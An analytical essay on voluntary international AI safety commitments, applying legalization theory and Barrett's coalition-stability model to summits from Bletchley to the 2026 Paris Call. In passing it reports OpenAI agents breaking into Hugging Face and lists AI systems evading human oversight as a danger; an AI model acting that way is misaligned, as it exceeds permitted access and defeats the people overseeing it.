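# Recruiting governments and AI developers into voluntary international safety commitments

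## Voluntary AI safety commitments since 2023

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by a government or company about how it will build, test or oversee advanced AI. No court or treaty body can enforce it. In July 2023, the White House obtained commitments from seven American companies. That November, 28 governments and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. More texts followed every year, including the Paris Call of November 2026, which both prime ministers and chief executives signed. Governments and developers that sign the same text form a coalition. Its lead actor, usually a government, drafts the text, invites the others and bears the first costs.

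Such coalitions most want to recruit frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers listed dangers that included systems evading human oversight and systems helping non-state actors develop chemical or biological weapons. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) gives its signatories' reason for acting together: frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, so no single state, company or organisation can manage all the risks.

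### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, rate international arrangements on three scales. Obligation is how far the parties are legally bound, so that their conduct is subject to international law and its procedures and remedies. Precision is how unambiguously the rules define what the parties must, may or must not do. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make new rules.

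International arrangements differ in how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they delegate, and one can rank high on one scale and low on another. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property ranks high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water binds its parties and is quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise but creates no legal duty. Its signatories ensured this by specifying that nobody could register it with the United Nations.

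Rating obligation, precision and delegation each as high or low gives eight combinations. Four have low obligation, and a voluntary commitment can take any of these forms. Agenda 21, the programme that governments adopted in Rio in 1992, is detailed and has rather weak UN agencies to carry it out. The Helsinki Final Act is precise but has no agency behind it. Europe's High Commissioner on National Minorities is an office with a loosely worded mandate. The Group of Seven (G7), a group of large industrial democracies, is low on all three scales. A voluntary text can therefore become much more precise, and can give real work to an outside body, without becoming law. But Abbott and colleagues observe that court-like delegation almost never occurs with low legal obligation, so a lead actor who wants a tribunal for AI will probably have to ask for a treaty.

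Most of the AI texts resemble the G7's, and the Paris Call is a typical example. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions. In one fairly specific clause, the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. Another has developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which is presumably for the developer to judge. Oversight stays with national authorities. On incidents, the signatories committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and saw value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements. They set no deadlines or report format, and left open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

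Vague wording does more damage in international agreements than in domestic law, where courts will settle what a phrase like "due care" means. Courts rarely do this internationally, so, as Abbott and colleagues note, the actors that a vague norm is meant to govern mostly interpret it themselves. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed in Seoul, leave interpretation to the signatories. According to Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, each company promised not to deploy models beyond a threshold of intolerable risk that it sets itself.

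### Treaties, regulations, contracts and technical standards

A treaty creates stronger obligations than a voluntary commitment. Its parties must carry it out in good faith, even where their domestic law conflicts with it. A party that breaks it owes reparation, and the injured state may respond with proportionate countermeasures. The nearest example for AI is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Council adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature in September, and by 11 February 2025 it had 13 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

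A treaty can leave its parties a lot of discretion. The UN climate convention requires its parties to limit emissions, but lets them take their own national priorities and circumstances into account. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

Regulations apply whether or not the people they govern consent. When the US Congress caps emissions of a pollutant, it sets a definite limit that binds every resident and that courts can interpret. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places this kind of duty on developers of foundation models. A voluntary coalition cannot pass laws, but its member governments can pass them at home.

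Contracts seem closer to voluntary international commitments because the parties choose to enter them, but contracts are backed by courts. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, notes that a court can award damages for a broken contract, occasionally order performance, and fill the gaps in an incomplete contract. When an agreement between states is incomplete, only the states themselves can complete it.

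Technical standards are the hardest of these to tell apart from voluntary commitments. Abbott and colleagues class them with the Helsinki Final Act as precise but not legally obligatory, with little delegation. Standards and commitments differ in why actors comply. Actors have an incentive to follow a coordination standard if they expect others to follow it, as a company gains by using the file format that everybody else uses. But a developer that holds back a model for another month of testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. A safety commitment can be as precise as a technical standard, but developers may not have the same incentive to follow it.

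### Why governments choose informality

Lipson writes that informal agreements are the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. Governments use them even for serious matters, such as ending the Cuban missile crisis. He attributes their appeal to what they let governments avoid.

Voluntary commitments save governments time, mainly because they don't need ratification, the approval at home that a treaty requires after leaders have signed it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the rules for treaties, opened for signature in May 1969 but didn't enter into force until January 1980, once 35 states had ratified it. A head of government can join a declaration in an afternoon. The Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, and leaders from 20 countries had joined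 by that day, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). That is more countries than the Council of Europe convention attracted in its first five months, though signatories of the call took on much less.

An informal text is also easy to revise. This matters more in AI than in most fields. Brookings argued in 2024 that only a nimble, iterative process could keep pace with the technology.

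Informality also makes a commitment easy to leave. Lipson's notes give the example of SALT II, an arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that the United States never ratified. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviets reciprocated, a promise that did not require ratification. But President Reagan kept attacking the treaty, his administration argued for another year before he endorsed the promise, and even then it was unclear which parts of the treaty the United States would observe. Neither Congress nor the courts had to respect the promise. When Reagan restated it in 1985, he also reserved the right to respond to a new Soviet missile.

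Voluntary commitments are less credible than binding ones. States use treaties to stake their reputation on a promise, and the legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that they so often choose soft law or leave out monitoring, since promises between states are already hard to believe. Abbott and Snidal (2000) find this less puzzling. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, they argue that hard law has advantages, but that softer forms suit some problems better and actors often prefer them. Where states contest the norms and guard their autonomy, a binding and precise agreement may not be possible.

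Lipson argues that governments choose informal agreements partly to avoid visible national pledges. This part of his account fits AI imperfectly, because leaders sign AI declarations at summits, in front of the press. The promises are equivocal but public, so some reputation is at stake. Because his account is about states, it also leaves out another motive for informality. Only states and international organisations can be parties to a treaty, so a government that wants OpenAI or Mistral AI to sign the same document as a prime minister has to use something else.

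International commitments sometimes become more binding or more precise over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was openly aspirational, and a binding covenant on civil and political rights later spelled out ideas that it had only sketched. In the ozone regime, the Vienna Convention of 1985 already bound its parties, but in very general language, and the Montreal Protocol added exact rules two years later. AI coalitions are closer to the human rights case because they start with no legal duty to build on. Commitments do not always become more legalized, however. Abbott and colleagues mention the whaling regime, whose level of legalization stayed about the same while its substance changed, and exchange rates, where legalization seems to have declined.

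### Breadth and depth

None of the three scales measures how much a text demands. Depth is how far a text requires its signatories to depart from what they would have done anyway, and breadth is how many have signed.

A commitment can be precise without being deep, that is, without requiring much change in behavior. Abbott and colleagues illustrate this with drivers who normally go at 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 is precise but changes nothing, so its depth is zero. A sign that reads "drive slowly" is vague, but if these drivers take it to mean 10 miles per hour below their usual speed, they slow to 40, and its depth is 10. Similarly, a developer could sign a detailed testing protocol that merely describes its current practice.

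It is easier to get many signatories when a commitment asks little of them. In February 2026, 86 states including the United States and China signed the declaration of the New Delhi summit, which contained only voluntary, non-binding initiatives and no specific commitment to regulate. Critics found it too general to protect anyone, according to UNN's *86 countries signed a declaration on "safe" artificial intelligence*, which relays AFP. Commitments with fewer signatories are not necessarily stronger. The Paris Call has far fewer and includes a promise by developers to install shutdown mechanisms, but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak.

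### The record from 2023 to 2026

According to the Finnish announcement, 22 leaders from 20 countries signed the call. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) names 18 countries besides Finland and Norway, which matches the total of 20. There are two more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission.

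The number of countries that signed the declaration at the February 2025 Paris summit is less clear. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives 58, and Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* gives 61. The official text, Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), opens with participants from more than 100 countries, but that figure refers to attendance.

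Governments disagree about who signed the Paris Call. The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies. The Canadian prime minister's office, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), lists six states, ten companies and four civil-society organisations. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom appear only on the Dutch list, and the company Sakana AI only on the Canadian one, so late signatures do not easily explain the difference. Libnanews reports that the British and Japanese prime ministers attended the meeting. The Dutch list of states may record who attended, but this is a guess.

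In the remaining rows, the figures for Bletchley and Seoul come from Computer Weekly, and those for the 2023 White House commitments come from Brookings. The Hiroshima row gives the G7 membership. *Robust Internal Control* (NDTV Profit, 2026) is the source for the White House accord of September 2026, which it describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The absentees from the Finnish-Norwegian call are those that *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) singles out.

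| Commitment | Lead | Signatories | Did companies sign? | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | United States | 7 companies, later 15 | Yes, only companies | All other governments |
| Hiroshima Process, October 2023 | Japan, as chair of the G7 | 7 states and the EU | No, though its code of conduct addresses them | China, India |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 states and the EU | No | Neither the US nor China: both signed |
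| Seoul summit, May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Declaration: 10 states and the EU. Ministerial statement: 27 states and the EU. Company commitments: 16 companies | Yes, in a separate text | China, though the Chinese company Zhipu signed |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | France and India | 58 or 61 states, by differing press counts | No | US, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | India | 86 states, by AFP's count | Not the declaration | Neither the US nor China: both signed |
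| Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 | Finland and Norway | 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch | No, though it makes demands of them | US, China, United Kingdom, France |
| White House accord, September 2026 | United States | The US president and 6 companies | Yes: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | All other governments; Microsoft |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | France | 6 or 9 states and 9 or 10 companies, by differing official lists | Yes, in the same text as states | US, China; Google, Meta, xAI |

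A lead actor's first task is to get signatures, and the most important ones are hard to get. The United States and China have signed the same summit statement only twice, at Bletchley and at New Delhi. Leaders from several continents joined the Finnish-Norwegian call, but the United States and China, which have the most powerful developers, did not. France did not join either, and it launched its own text seven weeks later.

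Voluntary commitments have not become steadily more specific since 2023. Brookings judged the Seoul company commitments less specific than the 2023 White House commitments, which covered adversarial testing and the watermarking of AI-generated content, although the Seoul promise to set thresholds was new. Under the Finnish-Norwegian call, governments would convene when AI systems cross capability thresholds, which would be negotiated later.

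Each summit produces a new text, so each new host has had to recruit the coalition again. A government can leave by not signing the next text, and no state in the table had to withdraw from anything. The United Kingdom hosted Bletchley and co-hosted Seoul, then declined to sign in Paris nine months later. The United States signed at Seoul, stayed out in Paris and signed again in New Delhi. China signed at Bletchley, attended Seoul without joining its declaration, and signed again in Paris.

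## Why governments and developers hold back, and when a coalition is stable

Governments and developers can agree that AI ought to be safer and still refuse to sign, or sign and change little. One explanation is free-riding, which means benefiting from the safety that others' restraint produces without contributing to it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues attribute free-riding to safety being a public good. A good is public if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one party's use leaves no less for the rest. A stable climate is an example. When a developer stops its model from helping someone build a biological weapon, people everywhere are safer, but the developer alone has to pay for the testing and accept the delay. Companies and states therefore tend to invest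 too little in safety.

Competition makes restraint even harder. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that each company and each country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* mentions the common belief that the first lab with a fully self-improving model will pull permanently ahead, and adds that the heads of the top labs do not trust each other with that power.

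Governments also have reason to doubt that a partner's promise will last. A 2023 US executive order required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), this oversight disappeared with the change of administration.

### Barrett's model

Environmental treaties face the same difficulty. The economist Scott Barrett gave the standard analysis in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such agreements. States can refuse to join and members can withdraw, so an agreement survives only if its members prefer to stay.

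One of Barrett's two models determines the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders together. A simpler version fixes the terms, so a state either complies or doesn't. Suppose there are ten identical states. A state gives up 10 to comply, and its compliance gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 3. If *k* states comply, each of them gets 3*k* − 10 and every other state gets 3*k*.

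| States complying | Each complying state gets | Each other state gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | – |

A state that decides alone gives up 10 by complying and gets back 3, whatever the others do. So without an agreement no state complies and each gets 0, although each of the ten would get 20 if all complied.

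An agreement helps because its members decide together. Three members would each give up 10 to gain 9, so they would not contribute. Four members would each give up 10 to gain 12, a net gain of 2, while the six outsiders would each gain 12 without contributing.

This coalition of four is stable because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A fifth state would get 5 by joining, but it already gets 12 outside. If one of the four left, the other three would stop because compliance would no longer be worthwhile for them, and the payoff of the state that left would fall from 2 to 0. A coalition of five is not stable, because a member that left would get 12 instead of 5 while the remaining four kept complying.

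The number of states in a stable coalition depends on the ratio of cost to benefit and does not grow with the total number of states. With ten states, a coalition of four secures 80 of the 200 that full cooperation would bring. With a hundred states and the same costs and benefits, the coalition still has four members and secures 1,160 of a possible 29,000, or 4 per cent. In both of Barrett's models, agreements can do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation when many countries share the resource.

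In this example, the stable coalition shrinks as the benefit of compliance grows. If each state's compliance gave every state 6, two members would be enough to make compliance worthwhile, and the stable coalition would stop at two, although full cooperation would bring each state 50. If the benefit were only 1.1, all ten states would have to comply before anyone gained. The stable coalition would then include all of them, but each would gain only 1. So a long list of signatures, like the 86 states at New Delhi, is weak evidence that a coalition has achieved much.

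All this depends on what the remaining members do when one leaves. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, describe two competing concepts of stability in the literature. Under the first, used in the ten-state example, the remaining members do whatever then suits them best. The second, the core, usually assumes that the coalition falls apart when anyone leaves. On that assumption all ten states can hold together, since a state's payoff would drop from 20 to 0 if it left. But the threat is hard to believe, because the nine remaining states would have to give up 17 each to punish one deserter. In Barrett's second model, states interact repeatedly and can punish each other later, but only in ways they would not agree to call off. Its results for large numbers of states are no more encouraging.

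Osmani and Tol point out that the model cannot explain agreements with high membership, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The protocol restricted members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with states that stayed out, so joining gave a state better access to that trade.

### Club benefits and tipping points

A club benefit is a good that members can enjoy and non-members can be denied. If it is worth *e* to each member, a state that joins gives up 10 and gets back 3 + *e*, so it breaks even when *e* is 7. When *e* is above 7, a state gains by joining no matter how many others have joined, and the coalition grows to ten.

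A club benefit below 7 can shrink the stable coalition. If *e* is 5, the net cost of compliance falls from 10 to 5, and two members are enough to make compliance worthwhile. A third state would get 4 by joining and 6 by staying out, so the stable coalition has two members, compared with four without the benefit.

Researchers have proposed several club benefits for AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews plans for a joint laboratory that would pool members' money and talent. Under another proposal, an international organisation would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

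States do join similar clubs. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on securing AI supply chains, and Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow within a week. The declaration concerns chips, energy and logistics more than model safety, but members could withhold a place in a trusted supply chain from a state that refused to test its models. According to the text on the Government of the Netherlands' website, the states and companies that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security that month plan a publicly accessible repository, which could include testing protocols and results. They could reserve such a benefit for members, but outsiders will be able to use the repository just as freely.

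Some club benefits grow with membership. When members warn each other about dangerous incidents, for example, each new member adds its own warnings. If this benefit is worth 1 to a member for every other member, a state that joins when *n* others are already in gives up 10 and gets 3 + *n* in return, so it breaks even when *n* is 7. The first state to join is 7 worse off than if it had stayed out, and the loss shrinks by 1 with each state that follows, until the eighth breaks even. The ninth gains 1 and the tenth gains 2. With all ten in, each gets 29, and a state that left would get 27.

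The tipping point is eight members, beyond which recruitment continues by itself. But recruitment can also stall at three. Each of the three members gets 1, and a fourth state would get 5 by joining but 9 by staying out. If one of the three left, the other two would stop complying. A lead actor that stops recruiting at four or five members will probably lose some of them. Joining is a sacrifice until seven states are in, including the lead actor, so the lead actor has to pay the others to join or convince them that the rest will follow.

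It could also make the commitment take effect only when eight states have signed, just as the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties took effect only after 35 ratifications. A state then loses nothing by signing early. If seven have signed, the eighth gets 21 if it signs and 0 if it refuses, because there is no agreement without it.

Safety may also have a threshold. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) models a population of AI researchers who can follow or ignore a norm. The norm succeeds only if the share who follow it exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, with probability *r*, everyone loses a fraction *m* of what they have. If *r* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.4, each researcher loses a fifth of what they have, on average, when the norm fails. A researcher who could carry the group over the threshold by following the norm should be willing to give up anything less than that fifth to do so. But if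 the group is far below the threshold or well above it, one more researcher following the norm changes nothing, and each does better to ignore it.

### States are not identical

Unlike the ten states in the example, real states are not interchangeable. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, or about nine times according to *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026). Most states have no frontier developer. If one of them promises to test frontier models before release, others gain almost nothing from its compliance.

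This makes Barrett's result about large numbers less discouraging, because only a few states have to cooperate. Suppose just two states matter and each one's compliance is worth 6 to both. If both comply, each gets 12 − 10 = 2. If one stops, the other stops too and both get 0, so the full coalition is stable.

One powerful state might even comply by itself. Blomquist and colleagues call actors a "privileged group" if they have the resources to supply a public good and gain enough to do so whatever others contribute. A state that gained 12 from its own compliance would accept the burden of 10 without any agreement. But Blomquist and colleagues caution that great powers deciding separately may still provoke each other into racing.

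A coalition is harder to sustain because the two states that matter most are rivals. The outsider in the example gets 12 and benefits from the members' restraint only through the safety it brings. A rival can also overtake the members while they hold back. Some states give up more than others by complying, which makes them harder to keep as members.

An agreement can be worthwhile even if its members contribute unequally. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on games in which players act out an AI race, concludes that labs and states will probably contribute unequally to safety research, and that it is important for some to pay for it even if others free-ride.

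### Safety is only partly a public good

In the ten-state example, every contribution adds the same amount. Blomquist and colleagues call such cases aggregate efforts and say that developing common assessment standards for AI may be one. They also describe goods that need only one success. If one state funded a breakthrough in proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended, everyone could use the method. Other states would free-ride, but the method would still exist.

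Protection against other dangers depends on the weakest link. For example, a disease that escapes control in one country can spread to all. Suppose that each of the ten states gets 30 if all comply and 0 if even one does not. A state that stops complying saves 10 but loses 30, so no state wants to free-ride and the full coalition is stable. But no state will comply until it is confident that the other nine will. To the extent that AI risks are like this, a coalition without the United States and China does very little to reduce them, even if all its members comply.

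Many inputs to safety, such as computing power, research funding and skilled people, are not public goods, because they are scarce and their owners can withhold them. Governments may also want to keep safety tools private to preserve a technological advantage. Whatever members can withhold from outsiders can serve as a club benefit that helps a coalition recruit, but withholding it leaves outsiders less safe than they could be.

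### Compliance is hard to see

In the ten-state example, a member stays because the others would notice its departure and stop complying. A member that cheats undetected gets 9 from the other three members' compliance without complying itself, whereas an honest member gets 2. If the others catch the cheating, they stop complying and everyone gets 0. When the chance of this is *p*, cheating brings 9(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 2 if *p* is below 7/9, or about 78 per cent. Even a stable coalition therefore needs quite reliable inspection.

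Commitments about releasing AI models are easier to check than commitments about developing them, because releases are public and few people know what a company is training. *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the possibility that countries sign a safety agreement while continuing development through classified programmes or private companies. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in September 2026 that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A developer could visibly keep a promise to withhold capabilities while still racing to develop them internally.

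Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each frontier company. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check training as well as finished models. This would raise *p* for the companies that let them in, but would not help expose a classified state programme.

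Another approach is to reduce the advantage a state gains by cheating. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an agreement between two racing rivals is most stable when defecting first adds the least to a side's chance of winning. A proposal from more than two dozen researchers, reported in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, would work roughly this way. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models, perhaps for ten years, and make chips that can only run existing ones. A state that broke the agreement would still have its old chips, but it couldn't quickly buy the new ones it would need to race.

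### Leakage

The ten-state example also assumes that outsiders carry on as before when members slow down. If outsiders speed up, or the restricted activity moves to them, part of the benefit is lost. Suppose a coalition's developers hold back each new model for six months of extra testing. Some customers and engineers move to a developer outside the coalition, which uses the extra money and talent to train larger models sooner. The members have accepted the delay, but the most advanced model in the world may now be one that nobody has tested. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "regulatory flight" for the related danger that developers will move their activities to places with lighter rules.

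Suppose that leakage cancels half the benefit of compliance, so each state's compliance is worth 1.5 instead of 3. Each member of the coalition of four then gets 6 at a cost of 10, so the coalition collapses. At the same rate of leakage, compliance would be worthwhile only with at least seven members.

American politicians mostly have China in mind when they make this argument. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's version of the argument, which is that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. By this logic, American developers with a seven-month lead who paused for twelve months would end up five months behind.

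ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers might slow down too. They learn a great deal from American models, partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They also benefit from efficiency gains that American labs have already proved, and from training data that gets cheaper after a few months. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. If American labs held back their models for six more months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

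These estimates are rough. The figure for distillation, about six and a half months, rests on evidence that ChinaTalk calls scarce. ChinaTalk's argument is also strongest when American labs only delay release. In that case capabilities keep growing inside the labs, so the world gets more time for testing but progress doesn't slow. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its countermeasures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. If such measures keep working, Chinese labs will fall further behind, but an American slowdown will also do less to slow them.

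The argument also gives little reason to worry less about leakage between American companies. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign the Paris Declaration of November 2026, and they compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for the same customers with similarly capable models. If the signatories delayed a model, their customers could easily switch to one of these competitors.

Fear of leakage can keep states out even where actual leakage would be small. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see both the call to slow down and the refusal to do so as ways of containing China. A government that shares this view will not readily agree to slow down.

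### When safety pays for itself

The discussion so far has assumed that complying leaves a government or developer worse off overall. Many people in the industry doubt this. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic set out to show that a company could build carefully and succeed commercially, so that companies would compete on safety in a "race to the top".

Technical evidence supports this view. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that some safety techniques also make models perform better, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. Parrack also estimates that unsafe development has delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier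 pace might not have been slower overall.

States have sometimes given safety technology even to an enemy because doing so served their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks to prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation.

If complying is best for each party whatever the others do, no coalition is needed. In the ten-state example, a state would comply by itself once its private return rose from 3 to 10. The problem becomes one of coordination when complying is best for each party as long as the others comply too. The obstacle is then doubt about whether the others will comply, and a lead actor can help a lot by removing that doubt.

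Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use payoff tables to argue that people overestimate the incentive to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every field. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing. They then lower the payoff when both race, because a race makes catastrophe more likely, and the payoff from racing alone, because the winner may not end up dominating the loser.

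| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | With the risks of a race | With doubts about the winner's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This side races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other side races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order. In the last column, a side whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races, so racing is no longer strictly better. But it is never worse, and it is better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

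The situation is a true coordination game only if mutual restraint is worth more to each side than racing alone. Some argue that cooperation brings further benefits. If these raised the payoff from mutual restraint to 4, a government should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

Incentives to cooperate may well differ from one kind of safety work to another. Blomquist and colleagues list reliability improvements and technical alignment research, which aims to make systems act as intended, as closely tied to capability. Developers have commercial reasons to do this work anyway. Testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capability, and voluntary commitments mostly cover measures like these. Holding back a finished model is even harder to justify to shareholders. A coalition could therefore face a coordination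 game over common test formats and a free-rider problem over delaying releases.

The most useful evidence for telling coordination from free-riding would be what developers do when they expect all their rivals to comply. A free-rider would cut back, especially where nobody can check, while a developer in a coordination game would keep complying because it gains nothing by stopping. Evaluators inside the companies could observe this directly. It would also help to know what developers do when a rival openly abandons a commitment. If they keep to it, complying probably benefits them whatever their rivals do, but if they drop it, the cause could be either free-riding or failed coordination.

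Developers' actions in 2026 are mixed evidence about whether they will accept safety constraints voluntarily. OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and it did so without a coalition. When Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, OpenAI promised to follow, although a free-rider would have let Anthropic bear the burden alone. But the pause was a response to an emergency and the promise was about inspection, so neither shows that a company would accept a long delay while its rivals went ahead.

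Amodei no longer thinks that competition over safety is enough. In September 2026 he wrote that companies must also improve their models more slowly, and by early December he was proposing principles for legislation that included a speed limit, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

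## Who can lead a coalition

A lead actor drafts the commitment, convenes possible signatories, pays the first costs and persuades each recruit that the other members will keep their word. One government can do all of this, or several can share the work.

Oran Young's *Political Leadership and Regime Formation* (1991) distinguishes three kinds of leadership in international bargaining. Structural leaders use their power to reward states that agree and punish those that refuse. Entrepreneurial leaders use negotiating skill to broker between the main parties and find terms they can accept. Intellectual leaders change how the parties understand the problem. In AI, a state that controls advanced chips could lead structurally. A small state with good diplomats could lead only as a broker, while a scientist or a company might supply the ideas.

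Duncan Snidal argued in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a few smaller states can together replace a dominant power if they gain more from cooperating than they give up. He was responding to hegemonic stability theory, which holds that cooperation needs one dominant power to carry the burden and make the others comply. Snidal argued that this assumes smaller states cannot act together. The coalition of four in the ten-state example is the kind of group he described, since none of its members is dominant and all four gain by complying even while the other six free-ride.

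Whether a small group can do this for AI depends on what it controls. Suppose one of the ten states hosts most of the frontier developers and stays out. Compliance by each of the other nine might then be worth only 1 to every state, instead of 3. Even if all nine complied, each would get 9 and give up 10, so no group of them would gain by complying.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

In mid-September 2026, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was in close contact with foreign colleagues about AI. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports his remark that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Five days later, he and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched their call at the United Nations headquarters in New York.

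The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), contains three requests. The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes.

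Two of the requests leave governments a lot of work, but no signatory promised to do any of it by a set date. The leaders also didn't ask anyone to slow down research.

Stubb and Støre worked mainly as brokers. They published the call three days before President Trump was due to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and Stubb argued that guardrails would serve both the United States and China. He himself wanted a body like the IAEA inside the UN, but kept other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the subject, since both are more focused than the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* relays these remarks from Politico's reporting. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the initiative on the day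 it launched, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

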